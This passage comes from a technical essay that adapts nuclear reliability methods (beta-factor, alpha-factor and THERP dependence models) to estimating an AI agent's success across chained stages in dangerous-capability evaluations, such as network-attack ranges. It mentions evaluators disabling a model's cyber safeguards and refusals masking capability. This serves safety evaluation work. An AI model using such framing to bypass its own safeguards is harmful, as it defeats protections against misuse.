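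The previous section's mixture of easy and hard instances, with stage rates of 0.9 and 0.3, fits the same table. The mixture and the beta-factor model agree exactly for two stages and then diverge:

| Stages | Product estimate | Shared failure, beta = 0.5 | Easy and hard instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.360 | 0.450 | 0.450 |
| 4 | 0.130 | 0.253 | 0.332 |
| 10 | 0.006 | 0.045 | 0.174 |
| 20 | 0.00004 | 0.0025 | 0.061 |

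The two models diverge because an evaluator can infer different things from success at one stage. In the beta-factor model, a run that passes stage 1 has certainly escaped the shared failure, so passing further stages adds no information. The conditional stage rate rises from 0.60 to 0.75 at the second stage and stays there. In the mixture, each further success is more evidence that the instance is easy, so the rate keeps rising towards 0.9.

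An all-or-nothing failure describes some problems well, such as a broken tool that the agent needs at every stage, but not a network that is merely harder than usual, where the agent still passes some stages. So an evaluator who fits beta to two stages and applies it to ten could still underestimate the joint success rate by a large factor, as in the table.

The IAEA reports that the choice of common-cause model was unimportant in benchmark exercises in Europe and Scandinavia, provided that analysts used consistent data. An evaluator who has data only on pairs of stages cannot rely on that finding, because both models in the table fit those data perfectly. Lagos and Ávila, for example, gave 31 failure models the same beta factor for pairs of components before comparing them.

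The formula also works when stages fail at different rates. The numerator becomes the product of the stages' success rates, and c remains the probability of the shared failure. However, c cannot exceed the failure probability of the most reliable stage, because a shared failure would make that stage fail too. If three stages each succeed 60% of the time and a fourth succeeds 95% of the time, c is at most 0.05, and the joint success rate is at most 1.17 times the product. The three harder stages could depend on each other much more strongly than that, but the model cannot represent this because it assumes that every shared cause makes all the stages fail.

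### When success is the shared event

Stages can also succeed together for a shared reason. An agent attacking a network might discover that one administrator password works everywhere, or a single insight might unlock every part of a puzzle. The beta factor can describe this case if it refers to successes instead of failures. Let p be the success rate of each stage, and let βp be the probability of an event that makes every stage succeed. When successes are rare, the joint success rate is close to:

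P(all m stages succeed) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)ᵐ

This is the formula for redundant pumps with success in place of failure, because the agent must succeed at every stage, just as both pumps had to fail for the system to fail. A shared cause of success can therefore raise the estimated probability of completing a series of difficult stages as much as a shared cause of failure raises the probability that two reliable pumps both fail.

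In another invented example, four stages each succeed 10% of the time, so the product estimate is 0.0001. If a beta of 0.1 describes a shared success, one run in 100 gets through every stage because of the shared event, and the joint success rate is about 0.010. If it describes a shared failure, c is 0.09 and the series formula gives 0.1⁴/0.91³, or about 0.00013. The first result is about 76 times the second, even though the stage rates and beta are the same.

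Shared failures have little effect on the joint rate here because an agent that avoids the shared failure still has only an 11% chance of passing each stage. A shared success passes every stage at once, and it occurs in 1 of 100 runs, far more often than the 1 in 10,000 given by multiplying the stage rates. The shared-failure form would need a beta of about 0.87 to give a joint rate of 0.010.

The difference grows with the number of stages. With ten stages, the shared-success form still gives a 0.010 probability of passing them all, because the shared event occurs in one run in 100, and that run passes every stage. The shared-failure form gives about 2 in 10 billion.

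An analyst who reports a beta factor for an agent must say whether the shared event is success or failure. Nuclear analysts rarely have to, because the components they study nearly always work and the rare event of interest is failure. But an agent near the limit of its abilities rarely succeeds, so "10% of the probability is shared" could refer to the probability of success or of failure.

The two forms predict different patterns in the conditional rates. With shared failures in the four-stage example, the rate rises from 0.10 at the first stage to 0.11 at the second and then stays constant. With shared successes, it rises from 0.10 to 0.18, 0.59 and 0.94, because the few runs that reach the later stages are mostly ones in which the shared event occurred. However, only about 1% of runs pass the first three stages, so an evaluator would need several hundred complete runs to see a few that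 reach the fourth.

The shared-success form also makes the strong assumption that the insight works at every stage. If the insight worked at only the first three of the four stages and the agent had its usual 10% chance at the last, the joint success rate would be about 0.001 instead of 0.010. An evaluator who suspects a shared success should check that the insight applies to every stage before using the formula.

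### Three language models voting on one answer

Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, used the beta-factor model to study language models in a redundant system. Their agents looked up the official hazard statements for a chemical, such as a warning that it is highly flammable. Three models separately read images of the same European Chemicals Agency page, and a program kept each statement that a majority reported. An answer counted as correct only if it contained exactly the statements in the agency's record.

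The experiment covered nine chemicals, and each of the three models read each chemical's page ten times. Of the 270 attempts, 267 were usable. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini made no mistakes, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash failed on 7 of 87 attempts. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that companies can run on their own computers, failed on 30 of 90. All the failures were on the seven chemicals with more than one hazard statement.

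Tunctürk and colleagues calculated how often the vote would fail by splitting each model's failure probability into a shared part and a separate part, using the same algebra as the series formula. They set the shared part as a fraction of the best model's failure probability, because a cause that makes all three models fail cannot occur more often than the best model fails. They counted the vote as wrong whenever at least two models failed, which slightly overstates the failure rate because two models may leave out different statements. They also included the chance that the voting program itself fails.

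The study assumed a range of values for the shared fraction and for the voter's failure probability. The following selection shows the estimated probability that the whole system gives a wrong answer:

| Shared fraction | Voter never fails | Voter fails 1% of the time | Voter fails 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.47–6.11% | 4.43–7.05% | 8.30–10.80% |
| 0.5 | 3.48–6.54% | 4.45–7.48% | 8.31–11.21% |
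| 1 | 3.49–7.14% | 4.46–8.07% | 8.32–11.78% |

Each range shows how the estimate changes with the statistical assumptions Tunctürk and colleagues made before seeing the data. It does not include the uncertainty from testing so few chemicals. The best model alone had an estimated failure probability of 0.05–3.61%, and the middle model 8.22–12.63%. Voting protected against the worst model but was not clearly better than using the best one. When the voter failed 5% of the time, voting was hardly better than using the middle model.

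Raising the shared fraction from 0 to 1 makes little difference. The fraction applies to the best model's failure probability, which is small because that model almost never failed. This result depends on the choice of the beta-factor model and is not evidence that the three AI models fail independently.

The data could not settle that question. If failures were independent, Gemini and Qwen would be expected to fail together on about three attempts, but they never did. The failures were concentrated on particular chemicals, though, so this could easily have been chance. Of the seven chemicals with several hazard statements, Gemini failed on only one and Qwen on three, and Tunctürk and colleagues calculate that there would be no overlap by chance four times in seven. Repeated attempts on the same page are also not independent tests, so the effective sample size was between 9 and 267. When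 they treated each chemical as a single result, the estimated ranges for the vote and the best model overlapped too much to distinguish the two.

In practice, the vote gave a wrong answer once in 90 attempts, on a run where a server error had removed Gemini's answer. The two remaining models had to agree, and one left out a statement. The calculation did not include this case. Tunctürk and colleagues suggest estimating the shared fraction in future work from how often the models disagree on new inputs, instead of assuming it.

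A weakness shared by only the two weaker models could have mattered much more than one shared by all three. On chemicals with several hazard statements, Gemini failed on 10% of attempts and Qwen on 43%. If they failed independently, both would fail about 4% of the time and outvote GPT-5-mini. If every Gemini failure coincided with a Qwen failure, both would fail 10% of the time. The beta factor cannot represent a shared weakness that leaves the best model, GPT-5-mini, unaffected.

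## What does the alpha-factor model add?

The alpha-factor model, which Ali Mosleh and other reliability analysts developed in the mid-1980s, has a separate parameter for each number of components that fail together. It can therefore describe partial failures, which the beta factor cannot. For example, humidity might stop two of three pumps, or a missing software package might make an agent fail at only the two stages that need it.

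Partial failures matter most in a system that can survive one failure but not two. Suppose a plant has three identical pumps and needs two of them. Stott, Britton and colleagues, in *Common Cause Failure Modeling*, a comparison of aerospace and nuclear practice, give the approximate probability of losing such a system:

P(system fails) ≈ 3Q₁² + 3Q₂ + Q₃

Q₁ is the probability that one particular pump fails alone. Q₂ is the probability that a shared cause stops one particular pair but not the third pump, and Q₃ is the probability that it stops all three. If these were 1 in 1,000, 2 in 100,000 and 1 in 100,000, the system would fail on about 7.3 of every 100,000 demands, and 6 of those failures would come from the pairs, for which the beta-factor model has no term.

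### From counts to alpha factors

An alpha factor is the fraction of failure events that involve exactly k of the m components in a group. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*, give the estimator:

αₖ = nₖ / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ)

Here nₖ is the number of events in which exactly k components failed. Single failures count as events too, so the alphas add up to 1.

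In an invented data set, an agent attempts all four stages of a task on each of 200 instances, and the evaluator supplies a reference start state whenever the agent has failed an earlier stage. A failure event is an instance with at least one failed stage. One stage fails on 40 instances, two on 20, three on 10 and all four on 30, and no stage fails on the other 100. The alphas for these 100 failure events are therefore 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3.

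The agent failed 230 of its 800 stage attempts, a stage failure rate of 0.2875. The product estimate of the joint success rate is 0.7125⁴, or 0.258, but the agent passed all four stages on half the instances. If the stages failed independently at this rate, about 83 instances would have a single failure and one or two would have four. In the data, 40 instances have a single failure and 30 have four.

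### The probability that a specific set fails

Analysts use a fault tree to diagram which combinations of component failures cause a system to fail. The tree needs the probability of each basic event, such as the failure of stages 1 and 3 and no others. The alpha-factor model assumes that all sets of stages of the same size are equally likely to fail.

Let Qₜ be the probability that a given component fails from any cause, and let C(a, b) be the number of ways to choose b things from a. If every test covers the whole group, the probability that a specific set of k components fails is:

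Qₖ = [k / C(m − 1, k − 1)] × (αₖ / αₜ) × Qₜ, where αₜ = α₁ + 2α₂ + … + mαₘ

The term αₜ is the average number of failed components per event, which is 2.3 in the example. An event of size k contributes k failed components, so kαₖ/αₜ is the share of all component failures that happen in events of that size. Multiplying by Qₜ gives the probability that a given component fails in such an event. Each component belongs to C(m − 1, k − 1) different sets of size k, so dividing by that number gives the probability for one particular set.

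In the example, the probability that stage 1 fails as part of a double failure is 2 × 0.2/2.3 × 0.2875, or 0.05. Stage 1 belongs to three pairs, so the probability for each pair is 0.05/3, or 0.0167. Dividing the count of 20 double failures by six pairs and 200 instances also gives 0.0167.

Nuclear plants call this kind of testing non-staggered. Under staggered testing, a plant tests one component at a time, and if it fails, the staff then check the others. The formula becomes simpler:

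Qₖ = [1 / C(m − 1, k − 1)] × αₖ × Qₜ

Degonish (2026) gives both formulas in *Developing a Subset of Staggered Alpha Factor Parameter Estimates*, following NUREG/CR-5485, a 1998 NRC guide. According to the NRC, the staggered formula is equation 5.6 in that guide and the non-staggered formula is equation 5.7.

The formulas differ because staggered testing is more likely to find large events. Suppose an evaluator picked one stage at random on each of the 200 instances and tested the other three only if the agent failed it. The evaluator would find all 30 instances on which every stage fails, but only about 10 of the 40 with a single failing stage, because the random choice would miss that stage three times out of four. The expected counts are 10, 10, 7.5 and 30, which give quite different alphas:

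| Failed stages | Instances | Alpha, all stages tested | Alpha, one stage tested first | Possible sets | Probability for one set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0.400 | 0.174 | 4 | 0.0500 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.200 | 0.174 | 6 | 0.0167 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.100 | 0.130 | 4 | 0.0125 |
| 4 | 30 | 0.300 | 0.522 | 1 | 0.1500 |

Each formula gives the probabilities in the last column when used with its own alphas. An evaluator who runs every stage on every instance is using the non-staggered scheme and needs the formula that contains αₜ. Putting those alphas into the staggered formula would imply a joint success rate of 0.30 instead of 0.50. Degonish notes that analysts treat non-staggered testing as a good substitute for a real emergency, in which the plant needs all its components at once.

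This confusion also affects nuclear estimates. The NRC's standard plant models assume that all the data came from staggered tests. Degonish argues that this is right for emergency diesel generators, because plants test them one at a time and, if one fails, must check the other generator within 24 hours. For much other equipment, each plant chooses its own testing scheme, and the pooled data generally don't show which one it used. Stott and colleagues criticise the earlier view that alphas do not depend on the testing scheme. The issue became a practical one for NASA when its Constellation programme required engineers to use alphas.

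Degonish's figures for a pair of diesel generators show how much is at stake. Each fails to start on 2.22 of every 1,000 demands, and α₂ is 0.0087. The staggered formula implies that both fail on about 1.9 of every 100,000 demands, and the non-staggered formula implies about 3.8. (Degonish's table has half the second figure, apparently because the calculation omitted the factor k. Only the larger figure makes the single and double failure probabilities add up to the total.)

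### Why independent basic events give 0.595

The four-stage example has 15 basic events: four single failures, six pairs, four triples and one failure of everything. The agent completes the task only if none of them occurs. Fault trees usually treat basic events as independent, which gives:

0.95⁴ × 0.9833⁶ × 0.9875⁴ × 0.85 = 0.595

The observed rate is 0.500, so the tree is now too optimistic, even though its inputs came from the same data. The counts put each failing instance in exactly one category, according to which stages failed, so the probabilities of the 15 events add up to 0.5. The tree treats these events as independent, so several can occur on the same instance. This overlap lowers the share of failing instances from 0.5 to 0.405. The tree also implies a stage failure rate of 0.261, below the 0.2875 that the evaluator measured.

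Overlaps are this common only because the probabilities are large. If the same 100 failing instances had occurred among 20,000 instead of 200, the true failure probability would be 0.00500 and the tree would give 0.00499. Nuclear analysts work with probabilities of that size or smaller, so treating basic events as independent causes them almost no error. An evaluator of an agent that fails often should instead define the events as mutually exclusive, an option that Stott and colleagues mention for overlapping shared causes. Subtracting the events' total probability from 1 then gives a success probability of exactly 0.500.

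### When alphas tell an evaluator something new

The evaluator could have found the exact answer without the alpha-factor model. Counting how many stages fail on each instance requires results for every stage of every instance, and those results include the number of instances with no failures. Dividing that number, 100, by the 200 instances gives the joint rate.

Nuclear analysts, by contrast, cannot divide joint failures by demands, because their event database does not record how many times plants called on their equipment. As Troffaes, Walter and Kelly (2013) explain in *A Robust Bayesian Approach to Modelling Epistemic Uncertainty in Common-Cause Failure Models*, the alpha-factor model lets analysts estimate Qₜ from the plentiful data on single components and the alphas from the sparse data on joint failures.

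An evaluator could do something similar for a chain of stages that no one has run whole. The stage failure rate would come from separate tests of each stage, and the alphas from another task on which the agent attempted every stage of every instance. With mutually exclusive events, the formulas reduce to:

joint success rate = 1 − mQₜ/αₜ

The average instance has mQₜ failed stages and the average failing instance has αₜ, so the share of instances that fail is mQₜ/αₜ. This calculation does not assume that all pairs or triples are equally likely. If the agent failed each of four stages 20% of the time on a new network, and the alphas from the 200 instances applied there, the joint success rate would be 1 − 0.8/2.3, or 0.65, compared with a product estimate of 0.41.

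The weak point is the assumption that the alphas apply there. They can change even when the causes of failure stay the same, because they also count stages that fail together by chance, which happens more often at high failure rates. In another invented example, an agent fails each of four independent stages 40% of the time. More than half of its failing instances have two or more failed stages, and αₜ is 1.84. A better agent fails each stage 10% of the time, still independently. The plain product gives its true joint success rate, 0.9⁴ or 0.66, while the weaker agent's alphas would give 0.78.

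Applying these alphas to a weaker agent can give an impossible success rate. If the stage failure rate were 60%, the alphas from the 200 instances would imply a joint success rate of 1 − 2.4/2.3, which is negative. An agent that fails an average of 2.4 stages per instance must average at least 2.4 per failing instance, so its αₜ cannot be 2.3. Alphas are therefore safest to borrow from a task with a similar stage failure rate, though a similar rate is necessary, not sufficient, for them to transfer.

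### How nuclear analysts fill in the missing data

Idaho National Laboratory maintains the database of pooled American plant records for the NRC. Ma and colleagues report that it contains 164 common-cause events from 1997–2001, or 32.8 a year, but only 13 from 2017–2020, or 3.3 a year. The whole group failed in 25 of the earlier events and 2 of the later ones. This decline may be good for the plants, but it leaves less evidence for each new estimate. The laboratory updates its figures every five years from the latest 15 years of data, and Ma and colleagues warn that it may need a new method.

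Many failure reports are ambiguous. A test may find one generator broken and another worn, or two failures may occur weeks apart. Analysts score each component from 0 to 1 for how badly it had deteriorated. They also score how close together the failures were and how likely they were to share a cause. One event in Degonish's data involved inadequate maintenance of five generators. One failed while running, and the other four each scored 0.1. If we treat those scores as independent probabilities of failure, the event counts as 0.656 of a single failure, 0.292 of a double failure and 0.052 of something larger.

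Analysts cannot directly apply a record about five generators to a plant with two. They first calculate how the event would have affected two of the five chosen at random, which gives a 0.468 chance of one failure and a 0.046 chance of two. They then add these fractions to n₁ and n₂. Going from a small group to a large one is harder, since no one knows what the extra generators would have done. An evaluator applying alphas from a four-stage task to a ten-stage one would face the same difficulty.

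Even pooled counts are often zero for the larger events. Analysts therefore start with a prior, an estimate that they make before looking at the data, and update it. The usual choice for alphas is a Dirichlet distribution, which describes uncertainty about a set of fractions that add up to 1. The updated estimate is a weighted average:

estimate of αₖ = (nₖ + s × tₖ) / (N + s)

N is the number of observed events, tₖ is the prior estimate of αₖ, and s is the number of events the prior counts as. For pairs of diesel generators, Degonish had one joint failure to start and about 145 single ones, which on their own give an α₂ of 0.0068. The NRC's general prior for pairs, which has a mean of 0.0205 and counts as about 23 events, raises the estimate to 0.0087.

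The prior has much more influence when an event has never occurred. Troffaes and colleagues discuss a group of four components with 36 recorded events, 35 single failures and one double failure. An analyst who expected α₄ to be 0.005 and gave that prior the weight of ten events would get an α₄ of about 0.001. An analyst who started with equal alphas and gave them the weight of four events would get 0.025 from the same data. That is about 23 times as much, a variation Troffaes and colleagues call "somewhat alarming".

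They propose using a whole set of priors and reporting the lowest and highest results. By their formula, an analyst who has no prior opinion about α₄ and gives the prior the weight of one event would put α₄ between 0 and 0.027. With a weight of ten events, the upper limit would be 0.22. They consider weights between one and ten reasonable, so the range is wide, which seems fair for a kind of event not seen in 36 tries.

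A prior from the wrong equipment can also mislead. Ma and colleagues compared the general prior with priors for specific component types. The pump and generator priors were about 40–70% lower than the general one, the valve priors were 20–100% higher, and the strainer priors (strainers filter debris out of water) were two to three times higher. The differences were usually smaller after updating with data. The laboratory plans to use the component-specific priors in its next update, which covers 2011–2025.

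Analysts are cautious about applying alphas from one reactor even to its neighbour. The database records failures separately for each reactor unit, but some plant models also include joint failures across units. Ma and colleagues report a concern that the existing alphas would overstate the probability of these joint failures, because equipment in different units probably shares fewer weaknesses. The laboratory plans a limited study to check this.

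### Separating failures by cause

Ordinary alphas combine all causes, which can be a problem after a failure. If a pump failed because of a maintenance mistake, an inspector wants to know how likely that kind of mistake was to disable the second pump too. Plant operators complained that the standard method also counted causes unrelated to the event. Idaho National Laboratory looked at alternatives, including O'Connor and Mosleh's partial alpha-factor model, which represents coupling factors explicitly so that analysts can adjust it for a system's defences. The laboratory recommended a simpler option, the causal alpha-factor model.

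This model sorts failure events into five groups by cause (component, design, environment, human and other) and calculates separate alphas for each. The averages of these alphas, weighted by each group's share of all failure events, equal the ordinary alphas. For motor-driven pumps that fail to start, Ma and colleagues report an ordinary α₂ of 0.011, compared with 0.015 for design problems, 0.019 for human error and 0.035 for environmental causes. A failure event with an environmental cause is therefore about three times as likely as the average failure event to involve two pumps.

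Two reviews from 2026 nevertheless advise caution. Ma and colleagues, who include staff of the laboratory and the NRC, prefer alphas with component-specific priors because the causal version has to combine unlike components to get enough data, and its categories often do not match the shortcomings that inspectors are assessing. Ma and colleagues say no further research on the causal version is planned for now.

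Wishart, Kiper and Beckton (2026), in *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method*, raise the more basic problem that failures rarely have one cause. They repeat an NRC example in which humidity stopped a pump because maintenance staff had not sealed the control cabinet properly and a steam pipe then leaked. The database allows only one cause per event, usually the most immediate, and its codes are not always consistent. In one case, the record of a joint failure listed an installation error as the cause, while the records of the two individual failures listed an inadequate procedure.

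The way analysts code failures can even create apparent differences between causes. Events with an unknown cause include 2 common-cause failures and about 438 independent ones, which makes unknown causes look very unlikely to affect several components. Wishart and colleagues think the more likely explanation is that analysts investigate common-cause failures more thoroughly, or have fuller reports about them, and so seldom leave the cause blank.

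Extreme environmental stress is the opposite case, with an α₂ of 0.219, about ten times the general prior. But Wishart and colleagues argue that it does not belong in the model. When debris blocks a plant's water intake, for instance, the blockage both starts the emergency and disables the equipment. They recommend that analysts model the blockage and its consequences directly rather than treat the joint failure as random.

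Splitting the data five ways also leaves very little in each group. About a quarter of the causal estimates have an error factor above 20, and 5% have one above 10,000. The error factor is conventionally the ratio of the 95th percentile to the median, so those estimates are nearly worthless. Wishart and colleagues would drop every estimate with an error factor above 20 and ask experts for a number where analysts need one. They also suggest letting analysts divide an event between causes, for example half to wear and half to the maintenance that should have caught it, but this would require reassessing every failure in the database.

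An evaluator might want to separate an agent's failures by cause in the same way, such as missing knowledge, broken tools or exhausted budgets. The 200-instance data set has only ten instances with exactly three failed stages, so each of those three causes would have about three instances.

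## Which parts of nuclear practice carry over to an agent's stages?

Nuclear analysts developed the beta and alpha factors for equipment such as pumps, which are usually alike, seldom fail and stay in service for decades. An agent's stages involve different kinds of work, fail often and depend on a model that its developer may replace within months.

### Unlike stages and short records

Standard common-cause models treat the components in a group as interchangeable. According to the NRC's *Common Cause Component Modeling and Treatment of Cross-Unit Common-Cause Failures*, the components must all have the same reliability, so one that needs different failure data should generally be left out of the group. For example, some plants have an extra diesel generator for blackouts that differs from the main emergency generators, and the NRC would exclude it from their group. Few agent tasks would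 meet this standard. If an agent maps a network in 95% of attempts and steals a password in 30%, those two stages are not interchangeable.

The NRC acknowledges that leaving out unlike components can underestimate the risk, because different generators may still share maintenance practices and surroundings. In 1998, the packing that seals pumps failed in both motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps at one plant. The NRC still advises against modelling such shared parts explicitly, because the data are so limited. That may be reasonable for unlike pumps, which share only some parts, but an agent uses the same model at every stage, usually with the same tools and context window.

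*Common Cause Failures in PSA Applications* (Bäckström, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that relaxes the symmetry requirement, because its calculation does not start from one total failure probability for the whole group. An evaluator could go further and give every combination of failing stages its own probability, but ten stages have 1,023 such combinations, far too many to estimate from a typical test.

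Old records are also less useful for agents. Analysts can pool many years of plant data because the equipment changes slowly. AISI's first result for Mythos Preview on Cooling Tower was out of date by its next report, because a newer version of the model had completed the range. But unlike nuclear analysts, who have to wait for a reactor emergency, evaluators can create new records by running the agent again, though this may be expensive.

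### Failures that hide later stages

Plant staff can test the second pump after the first has failed. But in a strict chain, an agent that fails stage 1 never reaches stage 2, so evaluators cannot tell from that run whether it would have failed there too.

In the alpha-factor example, the agent failed all four stages on 30 of the 100 failing instances. The evaluator knew this only because reference start states let the agent attempt later stages after failing one. Without them, each failing run would have shown only its first failure. Counting those failures would give an α₁ of 1 and a beta of 0, as if no failures had a shared cause. The joint success rate would still be correct, because it depends only on how many runs the agent completed, which was 100 of 200.

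A shared cause can also begin partway through a sequence. According to an NRC report on sequences of human actions, an error affects different components depending on when the failure started. For example, a context window that fills up at stage 5 cannot explain an agent's failure at stage 2. The beta-factor model cannot represent such a cause because it treats shared causes as all-or-nothing.

### What could make an agent's stages fail together

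For digital control systems in reactors, Bao and colleagues separate failures inside the software from failures due to misleading or incorrect inputs. An evaluator needs a similar distinction between properties of the agent, which would also affect it outside the test, and faults of the test. The way agents work suggests several candidates:

| Shared cause | Agent or test? | Does it survive a reference start state? |
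|---|---|---|
| Missing skill | Agent | Yes, at every stage that needs the skill |
| Misread goal | Agent if the instructions were clear, test if they were ambiguous | Perhaps not, if the prepared state makes the goal obvious |
| Broken tool | Usually the test, unless the agent broke it or would face the same fault in real use | Yes, unless the evaluator repairs it |
| Refusal | Agent, though it reflects training or safeguards rather than skill | Perhaps, depending on how harmful the next stage looks |
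| Full context window | Agent if the limit is real, test if the evaluator set it too low | No, if the agent starts with an empty window |

Whether a refusal counts depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Refusals are part of how a released product behaves, but they hide what the model could do if someone removed its safeguards. That is presumably why AISI switched off the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's models before testing them on Zero Energy.

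An evaluator should repair a test fault and repeat the runs instead of including the fault in a beta factor. In the earlier beta-factor example, a shared failure ruined 20% of runs and the agent otherwise passed each of four stages 75% of the time, so the joint success rate was 0.253. If the shared failure came from a tool installed wrongly for the test, fixing the tool would raise that rate to 0.75⁴, or 0.316. The 0.253 figure is correct for the faulty test but understates what the agent can do.

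In the same example, the accuracy of the milestone method depends on whether the shared cause of failure survives a reference start state. If the cause persists, the agent passes each later stage 60% of the time, and the product estimate is 0.6⁴, or 0.130. If the prepared state removes the cause, as it might with a misreading of the goal, the agent passes each later stage 75% of the time. The product is then 0.6 × 0.75³, or 0.253, which is the correct value. The method is therefore less accurate when the shared cause is a missing skill than when it is a problem that a fresh start removes.

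### Rules for successive human actions

Analysts have separate rules for a person who carries out several tasks in order, whose situation is closer to an agent's than a group of pumps is. *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980; final edition 1983) sets out these rules as the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). Even when one person's tasks are different, they can depend on each other because they share influences such as skill, attitude, expectations and stress, or because a mistake in one makes the next harder.

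THERP has five levels of dependence. Let p be the probability of success on a task considered in isolation. If the previous task succeeded, the probability becomes:

- low dependence: (1 + 19p)/20
- moderate dependence: (1 + 6p)/7
- high dependence: (1 + p)/2

Suppose a task has success probability p on its own. After a success on the previous task, THERP keeps this probability at p under zero dependence and raises it to 1 under complete dependence. The three formulas in between move it a twentieth, a seventh or half of the way from p to 1. For p = 0.75, they give 0.76, 0.79 and 0.875. After a failure, THERP applies the same formulas to the probability of failing the next task.

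The following invented example applies the success formulas to an agent with p = 0.6 at every stage. The joint success rate is 0.6 multiplied by the conditional stage rate once for each later stage:

| Dependence | Conditional stage rate | Joint rate, four stages | Joint rate, ten stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.600 | 0.130 | 0.006 |
| Low | 0.620 | 0.143 | 0.008 |
| Moderate | 0.657 | 0.170 | 0.014 |
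| High | 0.800 | 0.307 | 0.081 |
| Complete | 1.000 | 0.600 | 0.600 |

These rates are well outside the range Swain and Guttmann had in mind. Most tasks in a nuclear plant succeed at least 99% of the time, and even high dependence raises a 99% success rate only to 99.5%. They were mainly concerned with failure, where dependence has a much larger effect. Under high dependence, an operator who has just failed one task has about a 50% chance of failing the next, even if the second task normally goes wrong once in 1,000 attempts. Swain and Guttmann chose the spacing of the dependence levels to give sensible failure probabilities and then used an equivalent spacing for success.

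THERP also assumes that each task depends only on the one immediately before it, a simplification that Swain and Guttmann call "not entirely valid". For stages with equal success rates, the conditional success rate therefore rises after the first stage and then stays constant, as it does with shared failures in the beta-factor model. In the earlier mixture of easy and hard instances, it keeps rising, and the joint success rate for ten stages was more than twice the rate under THERP's high dependence level.

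THERP's dependence formulas also cause problems when stages have unequal failure rates. Swain and Guttmann wrote that related tasks usually have error probabilities within a factor of three of each other, but they considered the formulas valid for much larger differences. Herberger and Boring (2016), in *Human Failure Event Dependence*, showed that the formulas are consistent with Bayes' law only if the two events are equally likely. In their example, the first event has probability 0.7 and the second 0.04, so the second can occur in at most 0.04/0.7, or 5.7%, of the cases where the first does. THERP's low-dependence formula gives 8.8%.

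An evaluator who puts marginal stage rates into the formulas can get equally impossible results. Suppose an agent passes stage 1 on 90% of instances and stage 2 on 20%. The high-dependence formula gives a conditional rate of 60% for stage 2 and so a joint success rate of 54%, but the joint rate can't exceed the 20% rate for stage 2 alone. If the hard stage came first, the same formula would give a joint rate of 19%.

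Herberger and Boring propose setting the dependence levels between independence and the strongest dependence that the two probabilities allow. Their version of high dependence is halfway between those limits. In the example, the joint rate must be between the product, 0.18, and the lower of the two stage rates, 0.20, so high dependence gives 0.19 whichever stage comes first. This seems a better starting point for agents, whose stages often have very different success rates.

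### How analysts choose a level

Swain and Guttmann say there are "no set rules" for choosing among low, moderate and high dependence. They advise analysts to assume more dependence when tasks are close together in space or time, or when the operator thinks of them as parts of one job. If two levels seem plausible, they recommend the higher one. They note that this gives the more optimistic estimate when every task in a chain must succeed. An evaluator who fears that an agent could complete a cyberattack would consider this choice cautious, because it raises the estimated chance that the attack succeeds.

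They illustrate the levels of dependence with someone checking their own tax return. If the person immediately re-adds a column of figures in the same order, dependence is high because they are likely to repeat any mistake. Adding in the opposite direction reduces it to low, and waiting a day makes the arithmetic essentially independent. But if an instruction on the form is ambiguous, the person will probably misread it the same way the next day. Clearing an agent's context window might similarly stop it repeating a slip without helping it understand a badly written instruction.

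Two careful evaluators could easily disagree by one level of dependence, and that difference has a large effect on the result. In the invented example, high dependence gives 1.8 times the joint success rate of moderate dependence with four stages, and nearly six times with ten.

The levels also came from judgment rather than measurement. Swain and Guttmann tried other spacings and rejected them because the joint failure probabilities seemed unrealistic. They called their final choices interim values, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades (Yang and Park, 2026, *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*).

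Yang and Park estimated the degree of dependence from the errors of student operators starting up a simulated reactor. On their scale, 0% means independence and 100% means that failing one action makes failing the next certain. THERP's low, moderate and high levels correspond to 5%, 14% and 50%. The eight pairs of actions in their example calculation had dependence of 20% to 100%, all above THERP's moderate level.

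These estimates are very uncertain. Each pair had only 12–16 trials, with one or two where both actions failed. Yang and Park also had to assume a failure rate for each action without influence from earlier ones. They used 0.001, because the failure rates in the experiment already included that influence. For one pair, students who failed the first action failed the second about 53% of the time, which gave a dependence of 53%. But students failed that second action in a third of all trials. If its failure rate without dependence was close to a third, the same results would imply a dependence of only 30%.

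Yang and Park's preliminary analysis also suggests that dissimilar actions can depend strongly on each other. Dependence was weaker when two actions used different parts of the control interface, but stronger when they involved different kinds of thinking. Yang and Park suggest that diagnosing a problem and then acting on it may be one continuous task. An agent that finds a weakness in a network and then exploits it might show the same pattern.

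A newer NRC method, IDHEAS-ECA, requires analysts to identify how one failure changes the context of later actions and then recalculate the later probabilities. This still takes judgement, but the analyst has to name a mechanism. Swain and Guttmann preferred real data to their own model wherever data existed. An evaluator who can run an agent through the whole task often enough should measure the conditional rates instead of choosing a dependence level.

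### When one uncertain estimate feeds every stage

The calculations so far treat p as known, but an evaluator has only an estimate of it, and the same uncertainty may apply to every stage. Nuclear analysts call this state-of-knowledge correlation. *How to Treat SOKC Effects in PSA Quantification* (Choi, 2017) explains that it arises when analysts use the same data to estimate the failure probabilities of several similar components. If the data make one pump look too reliable, they do the same for the others.

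Suppose two pumps fail independently with the same unknown probability q, so that both fail with probability q². An analyst who squares the mean of q underestimates the risk by leaving out the variance of q, which Eckhardt and Lee's formula includes. This is a case of Jensen's inequality, which Deng (2018) uses to explain why the correlation matters in reactor studies. By this inequality, the average of a function that curves upwards, such as q², is at least as large as the function of the average. The same applies to an agent with m independent stages and an unknown success rate p at each stage. Its joint success rate is pᵐ, so raising the mean of p to the power m can underestimate it.

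The algebra is the same for shared difficulty, but there the average is over instances, while here it is over the values the evaluator thinks p might have. This effect can therefore arise even if every instance is equally hard and the stages are independent in every run. More testing reduces the evaluator's uncertainty, but not the variation in difficulty between instances.

In an invented example, an evaluator believes that an agent has the same success rate at every stage, but the evidence is worth only six successes in ten attempts. A beta distribution, which is unrelated to the beta factor, can represent this uncertainty with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of about 0.15. The following table compares the product of the means with the mean of the product:

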